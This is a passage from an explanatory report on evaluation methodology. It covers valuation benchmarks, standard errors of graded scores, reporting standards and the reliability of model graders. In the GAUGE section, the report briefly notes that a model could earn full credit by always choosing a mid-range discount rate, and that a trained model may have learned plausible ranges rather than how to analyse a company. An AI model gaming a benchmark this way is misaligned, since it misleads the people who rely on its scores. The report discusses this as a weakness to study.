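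The researchers used 137 spreadsheets in which practising analysts had valued 65 companies, with two or three analysts working independently on each. They treated one analyst's spreadsheet as the answer key and graded another's against it on up to nine quantities. For example, revenue forecasts had to be within 5% of the key, and the value per share within 10%. The score was the share of quantities within tolerance.

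The median score was 0.33, and 93% of scores were below 0.70. Lu and colleagues graded each pair of spreadsheets in both directions, so the 108 scores come from about 54 pairs. Many scores are also coarse, because the researchers included any pair with at least three quantities to compare. Neither problem can explain scores this low. When the researchers made every tolerance four times as wide, a third of the scores were still below 0.70.

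| Quantity | Comparisons within tolerance |
|---|---|
| Interest rate on safe government debt | 66% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% |
| Extra return investors expect from shares | 42% |
| Tax rate | 32% |
| How strongly the share moves with the market | 27% |
| Long-term growth rate | 27% |
| Value per share | 24% |
| Discount rate for the company | 13% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that analysts agree most on what they can observe and least on what they must judge. The pattern isn't perfect, since analysts agreed less often on tax rates than on the return investors expect from shares, which is harder to look up. The order also depends on the tolerances. When they are three times as wide, agreement on the discount rate rises to 56%, above agreement on the long-term growth rate or the value per share.

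Small differences in judgement can produce large differences in value. The discount rate is the yearly return that a company's lenders and shareholders require. If a company will produce cash of $C$ next year, growing at a rate $g$ forever, and the discount rate is $r$, it is worth

$$V = \frac{C}{r - g}$$

With growth of 2.5% and a discount rate of 9%, the company is worth about 15.4 times next year's cash. Two analysts in the study typically differed by 1.47 percentage points on the discount rate. Raising it from 9% to 10.47% lowers the value by 18%, to 12.5 times next year's cash. Their estimates of value per share typically differed by 25%.

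Some of these analysts worked from different years' accounts, which would justify different values. But the median score stayed at 0.33 when Lu and colleagues compared only spreadsheets based on the same year. None of the 14 share-price comparisons in that group fell within 10%.

### Scoring against a range

Two analysts' answers can differ because one of them added up a column incorrectly, a mistake the analyst will usually fix once a colleague points it out. They can also differ because the analysts disagree about next year's growth, even after reading the same accounts, making no mistakes and talking it over. Grading against a single reference answer penalises both kinds of difference equally and makes the result depend on which analyst wrote the key.

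Lu and colleagues built a benchmark, GAUGE, to try to separate them. Software checks whatever has a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. Serious failures cap the total score, so a spreadsheet that passed 96% of its checks but didn't balance in any forecast year got 40 out of 100. For some quantities that require judgement, the benchmark gives full credit for any value within a range drawn from professional practice.

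For the discount rate, the range extends 3.74 percentage points from the reference analyst's figure, because nine in ten pairs of analysts differed by no more than that. The researchers then narrow it to the values most analysts use in the same industry. Suppose the reference figure is 9% and the industry's usual values run from 7.5% to 11.5%. If the extension applies in both directions, the final range is the same as the industry's. A model that uses 10.5% gets full credit, although it would fail if graded against the reference figure alone, with half a point allowed either way. A model that uses 13% gets partial credit, and one that uses 14% gets none.

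In a test with 55 people, senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100 on GAUGE, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best of 24 AI agents, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4. The human results are good evidence that the benchmark rewards expertise. Grading against one analyst would have failed most professionals, but only two of the 56 scored items use ranges from professional practice. A model grader judges 23 items. One item still compares the forecast profit margin with a single hidden reference.

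Ranges have weaknesses too. If most analysts in an industry are too optimistic, the range will reflect that optimism. A model could also earn full credit on many companies without analysing them, by always choosing a discount rate in the middle of the industry's range. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on examples from GAUGE, its valuation scores improved, but they suspect that it had mainly learned where plausible values lie.

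## What grading procedure would support a headline claim?

A developer who wants a trustworthy score must first decide how many graders and questions to use. Generalizability theory gives the likely error of an average score for any combination of the two. If every grader scores every answer, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_g^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mn}}$$

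Here $m$ is the number of graders and $n$ is the number of questions. The graders' severity has standard deviation $\sigma_g$, and the quality of the model's answers has standard deviation $\sigma_q$ across questions. The residual, $\sigma_e$, covers everything else, such as one grader's dislike of one argument. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives the rule behind the formula, which divides variance from the graders by $m$, variance from the questions by $n$, and variance that depends on the combination of grader and question by $mn$.

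Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 points on a six-point scale. These figures are invented. For two graders and eight essays,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{2} + \frac{0.36}{8} + \frac{0.64}{16}} = \sqrt{0.080 + 0.045 + 0.040} \approx 0.41$$

If the reported average is 4.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.4 to 5.0. Grading a hundred essays instead of eight nearly eliminates the second and third terms, but the standard error is still about 0.29 because the first term doesn't depend on the number of essays.

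| Graders | 8 essays | 32 essays | 100 essays | Unlimited essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Adding six graders to the original two reduces the error slightly more than adding 92 essays, and requires 64 readings in total instead of 200. In the earlier comparison for licensing exams, adding cases worked better than adding graders, but that comparison assumed that each case had different graders, so differences in their severity averaged out across cases.

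A developer can get much of the benefit of extra graders without adding readings by splitting the essays among them. If two graders each read all 32 essays, the standard error is 0.32. If eight graders split the same 64 readings equally, with two graders per essay, it drops to 0.20. Having all eight read every essay takes 256 readings and only lowers the error to 0.18.

The formula needs the question term if the claim is about bar exam questions in general. If the claim is only about the eight questions on one exam, the term is unnecessary, and the error for two graders falls from 0.41 to 0.35.

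The formula also assumes that graders are a random sample of the people whose judgement matters. If the graders all overrate long answers, the standard error doesn't reflect that shared bias, so it can be tiny even when the panel's result is wrong.

Real projects also have to estimate the three standard deviations. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find out where most of the variation comes from. That advice is for model graders, but it also works for human graders if the pilot includes enough graders. If ten graders each score many answers and their averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, the true standard deviation across all graders could plausibly be from 0.28 to 0.73. With two graders, the range is too wide to be useful.

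### When the claim is a comparison

A grader who favors one model's answers distorts the gap between two models' scores, unlike a grader who is equally harsh on every model. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured it using about 350,000 verdicts by model graders. When one grader scored 30 MT-Bench answers per model from 0 to 5, two models' averages had to differ by 0.63 points for the gap to be distinguishable from error. With 80 questions, the threshold was still 0.54.

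Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all below the threshold, with a median of 0.17 points. The nine graders used to set the threshold included a deliberately weak one, so a panel of current models would probably have a lower threshold.

Having graders pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, almost eliminated this kind of disagreement. But it introduced an order bias, with models winning 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for this on average.

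### Which error does each safeguard remove?

More graders reduce only the errors that differ from one grader to the next. Other errors need other remedies.

| Safeguard | Error it removes or reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers mixed into the same pile | Severity towards all answers | A liking or dislike for the model's style |
| Independent graders | Random error, differences in severity, and the developer's influence | Biases that the graders share |
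| A rubric fixed in advance | Rules chosen to suit the results | The rubric author's strictness |
| Calibration | Differences in severity | A wrong standard that the whole panel adopts |
| Adjudication in both directions | Individual mistakes, without favouring the model | Mistakes that both graders make |
| Published answers and individual scores | None directly, but outsiders can find and measure errors | Errors that nobody looks for |

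The most useful step in supporting an exam claim is to mix human answers in with the model's, so that the model's score can be compared with people's. The human answers should come from ordinary candidates across the full range, not only from successful ones. In Brennan's invented writing test, graders' general severity has a variance of 0.02, and their tendency to favour particular candidates has a variance of 0.04. Grading the human and model answers together removes the effect of general severity from the comparison, but not the effect of favouring particular candidates. Even with perfect grading, a percentile near the middle has a standard error of about seven points if there are 50 human candidates.

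Graders should be independent of the developer and of one another. Someone other than the developer should choose them, and each should record a score before any discussion. The two graders of GPT-4's bar exam answers reported only the scores they agreed on after debate.

A rubric fixed in advance should include rules for awkward cases. In the study of ChatGPT on the medical licensing exam, the treatment of "indeterminate" answers changed one score by 30 percentage points. If the researchers had announced a rule beforehand, readers would know which score to use. The rubric should also set how many attempts the model gets and which one counts.

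Calibration works by reducing $\sigma_g$. In the example with two graders and eight essays, halving $\sigma_g$ from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the standard error from 0.41 to 0.32, the same reduction as doubling the number of graders. But research on examiners suggests that training often leaves much of their severity unchanged, so expecting to halve $\sigma_g$ may be optimistic. Calibrating on old exam papers with official grades, as bar examiners could, is also safer than calibrating on the model's own answers. A panel that practises on the model's answers may agree on a standard that is too generous, and its close agreement will then be falsely reassuring.

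Adjudicating only the failures inflates a score, even if the adjudicator never makes a mistake. Suppose a model meets 700 of 1,000 rubric criteria and a grader gets 10% of the verdicts wrong in each direction. The grader passes 630 of the 700 and, mistakenly, 30 of the other 300, for a total of 660. Reviewing only the failures raises the total to 730, while reviewing every verdict gives the correct total of 700. Reviewing only the cases where two graders disagree takes less work and favours neither passes nor failures, but it misses errors that both graders made. Reviewing a random sample of the agreed cases would show how common those errors are.

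Publishing a model's answers helps only if someone regrades them. ChatGPT's answers to medical exam questions were published, but apparently nobody ever regraded them. A developer could pay a second panel to grade the answers before it announces the score.

### What do reporting standards ask for?

In 2011, Jan Kottner and colleagues published *Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, a standard for studies of agreement in health and other fields. Under these guidelines, researchers should describe the graders and how they were selected, explain the choice of sample size, and state whether the graders worked independently and what they knew. They should also report a measure of uncertainty with every agreement figure. The peer check in the bar exam study would fall well short of this standard.

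Standards for AI evaluations are newer and mostly concern model graders, and companies don't have to follow them when they announce a score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) lists a "datasheet" by Usami and colleagues, which sets out what to report about a model grader, and separate guidance on which agreement statistics to give. Anand asks researchers to state which graders they consider acceptable, use a benchmark's own grading instructions, and report the smallest difference their test can detect.

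Anand also checked what researchers disclose. Anand sampled 320 of the 628 papers that matched a set of searches. Of those 320, 227 compared systems using a model grader.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which model did the grading | 91.2% |
| Number of questions | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the model grader | 38.8% |
| Whether anyone repeated the evaluation | 19.8% |
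| A control for the order of answers | 15.9% |

(The caption of Anand's table gives the total as 92 papers, but the percentages fit 227.)

A language model extracted these details and agreed reasonably well with a person (kappa 0.73), so the rates are approximate, but small coding errors wouldn't change the overall pattern. More than half of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. The audit covered only evaluations by model graders, so it doesn't show whether studies with human graders disclose more.

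### Can a model do the grading?

A model grader can score thousands of answers affordably, doesn't get tired, and can be very consistent. In Lin (2026), *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, model graders scored answers to 24 free-text questions from Taiwanese national exams. The choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and 73% of repeat gradings were identical. Larger, more expensive models gave almost the same scores as cheaper ones.

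Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, and it turned out to be the most important part. When Lin removed the scoring criteria but kept the official answer, the intraclass correlation between graders barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7% of full marks. So the results support using cheap model graders where an official answer exists. They are much weaker evidence for using them on a business plan or an essay, which may have no official answer.

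The 0.2% also comes from a narrow group of graders. The six graders in the main experiment were two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and no person graded the answers. Lin checked the scale by adding blank answers, which got zero, and official answers, which got nearly full marks. This check rules out gross failures, but most answers that people want graded are somewhere in between. On essays, the scores for all six sets of answers fell within a range of 4% of full marks, and Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't distinguish them.

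Sunkavalli's results are far less encouraging. Twelve models from four providers graded 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. All twelve correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlation would have missed the gap. These results don't contradict Lin's, because the essays had no official answer and the graders were more varied.

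Model graders also change when companies update them. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores, by up to 133 points. If a developer compared this year's model with last year's using an updated grader, part of the apparent progress could come from the grader.

Having the same grader repeat the grading doesn't correct for how harsh or lenient that grader is. Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, had ChatGPT grade 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course in five separate sessions. The sessions produced almost identical scores, which shows that five runs of one model are closer to one grader than to five. Their average was 1.34 points out of 10 below the human expert's, but only one expert graded the answers, so the study can't show who was right.

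Panels of different models help less than their size suggests, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used 5,003 human-labeled verdicts to compare three language models with Jev, a different kind of model that chooses among fixed verdicts without writing an explanation. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" here means different from the human label, so the models may have been right in some of these cases.

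Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a large panel. If the severities of any two graders have a correlation of $\rho$, a panel of $m$ graders reduces the severity error only as much as this many independent graders would:

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Eight graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent graders. The same formula applies to people who trained together or share a professional outlook, but developers can at least recruit people from different backgrounds.

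### Better agreement than between clinicians

Researchers usually justify a model grader by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. For example, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between its model graders and the combined labels of five experts, within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. It concludes that this supports using the model graders for the whole benchmark. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the kappa between the model grader and an expert was only 0.52 on one task, but the kappa between two experts was little higher, at 0.54.

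The best-known medical example is MedHELM, a collection of tests of clinical work. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had a panel of three models score free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the panel, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the answers. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the panel and the clinicians, and averaged 0.43 between clinicians. The *Nature Medicine* version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), argues that because the panel agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other, the method can grade open-ended answers at scale without much of clinicians' time.

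The difference of 0.04 is far too small to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the panel's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The results also point in opposite directions on the two sets of answers that the clinicians rated:

| Answers | Model panel with clinicians | Between clinicians | BERTScore with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes (31) | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Patients' questions (25) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
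| Both | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar an answer's text is to that of a reference answer, also agreed with the clinicians slightly better than they agreed with one another. But it can't judge whether a treatment is safe, so this level of agreement isn't enough to qualify a grader.

The comparison also favors the model panel. Bedi and colleagues compared the panel's average with the clinicians' average, but compared the clinicians with one another in pairs. An average is less noisy than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. By the standard formulas, if agreement between pairs of equally reliable clinicians is 0.43, agreement between one clinician and the average of two others would be about 0.51. The panel's 0.47 would then be slightly worse than a typical clinician's result, although the difference means little with so few answers.

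Before calculating these figures, Bedi and colleagues rescaled each grader's ratings to have the same average and spread. This is reasonable for testing whether graders prefer the same answers, but it removes differences in severity. The panel could have rated every answer a full point higher than the clinicians did and still scored 0.47, even though that difference would matter for a headline claim about a model's level.

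### Why agreement doesn't prove correctness

Human graders make mistakes, and a model grader can agree with them by making the same ones. Ranking graders by agreement alone can therefore place a flawed grader above a perfect one. Suppose a physician gives the right verdict on 80% of answers. A perfect grader would agree with that physician 80% of the time. A model that copied the physician's every verdict would agree 100% of the time, although only 80% of its verdicts would be right.

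Low human agreement also makes the test easier to pass. On HealthBench, two physicians agree about 78% of the time and pass about 77% of answers. A program that passed every answer without reading it would agree with a physician about 77% of the time. Readers could detect this program by its kappa of zero, but they couldn't use kappa to detect a preference for long or confident answers that the model shared with the physicians.

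The result also depends on which people the researchers ask. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared a model grader's scores for 1,600 summaries of news articles with ratings by three experts and five crowdworkers. The model's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's scores did.

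Both groups were reliable but apparently rated different things. The experts' scores varied with which system had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' scores varied mainly with which article it summarised. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The experts, unlike the crowdworkers, had also seen one another's scores before a second round of rating. A developer could honestly report that the model grader agrees well with people, or hardly at all, depending on which group it was compared with.

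Validation on students' answers can be more convincing when several people have graded each one. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* found that replacing one human grader with the best model and prompt kept or improved agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. But the researchers tested 523 combinations of prompt settings across 15 models, so the best one may have done well partly by luck. They still recommend checking model graders against people.

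A more direct test uses answers with known faults. Researchers can change a dose in a good medical answer and see whether the grader lowers the score. Ospanov and colleagues did something similar with convincing but flawed olympiad proofs. Such tests don't rely on people's overall opinion to measure whether the grader catches a particular kind of error, though they can't determine how many points a weak but harmless argument deserves.

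Human scores are still useful for correcting a model grader's severity. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can fix. In the worst case, the share of essays that a model grader wrongly failed, according to the human scores, fell from 56% to 10%.

The same method could work for a headline claim. Suppose a model grader gives 2,000 answers an average of 71%, and experts also grade a random 100 of them. If the model grader's scores for those 100 are on average six points higher than the experts', the corrected score is 65%. If the gap varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 30 points, the correction has a standard error of three points. One correction isn't enough if the grader favours some models over others, as GDPval's model grader may have done. Dubois and colleagues' statistical framework can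 estimate a separate correction for each tested model if experts grade some of each model's answers. The model grader reduces how much the experts have to read, but they still need to grade human answers too, because any severity they share stays in the corrected score.
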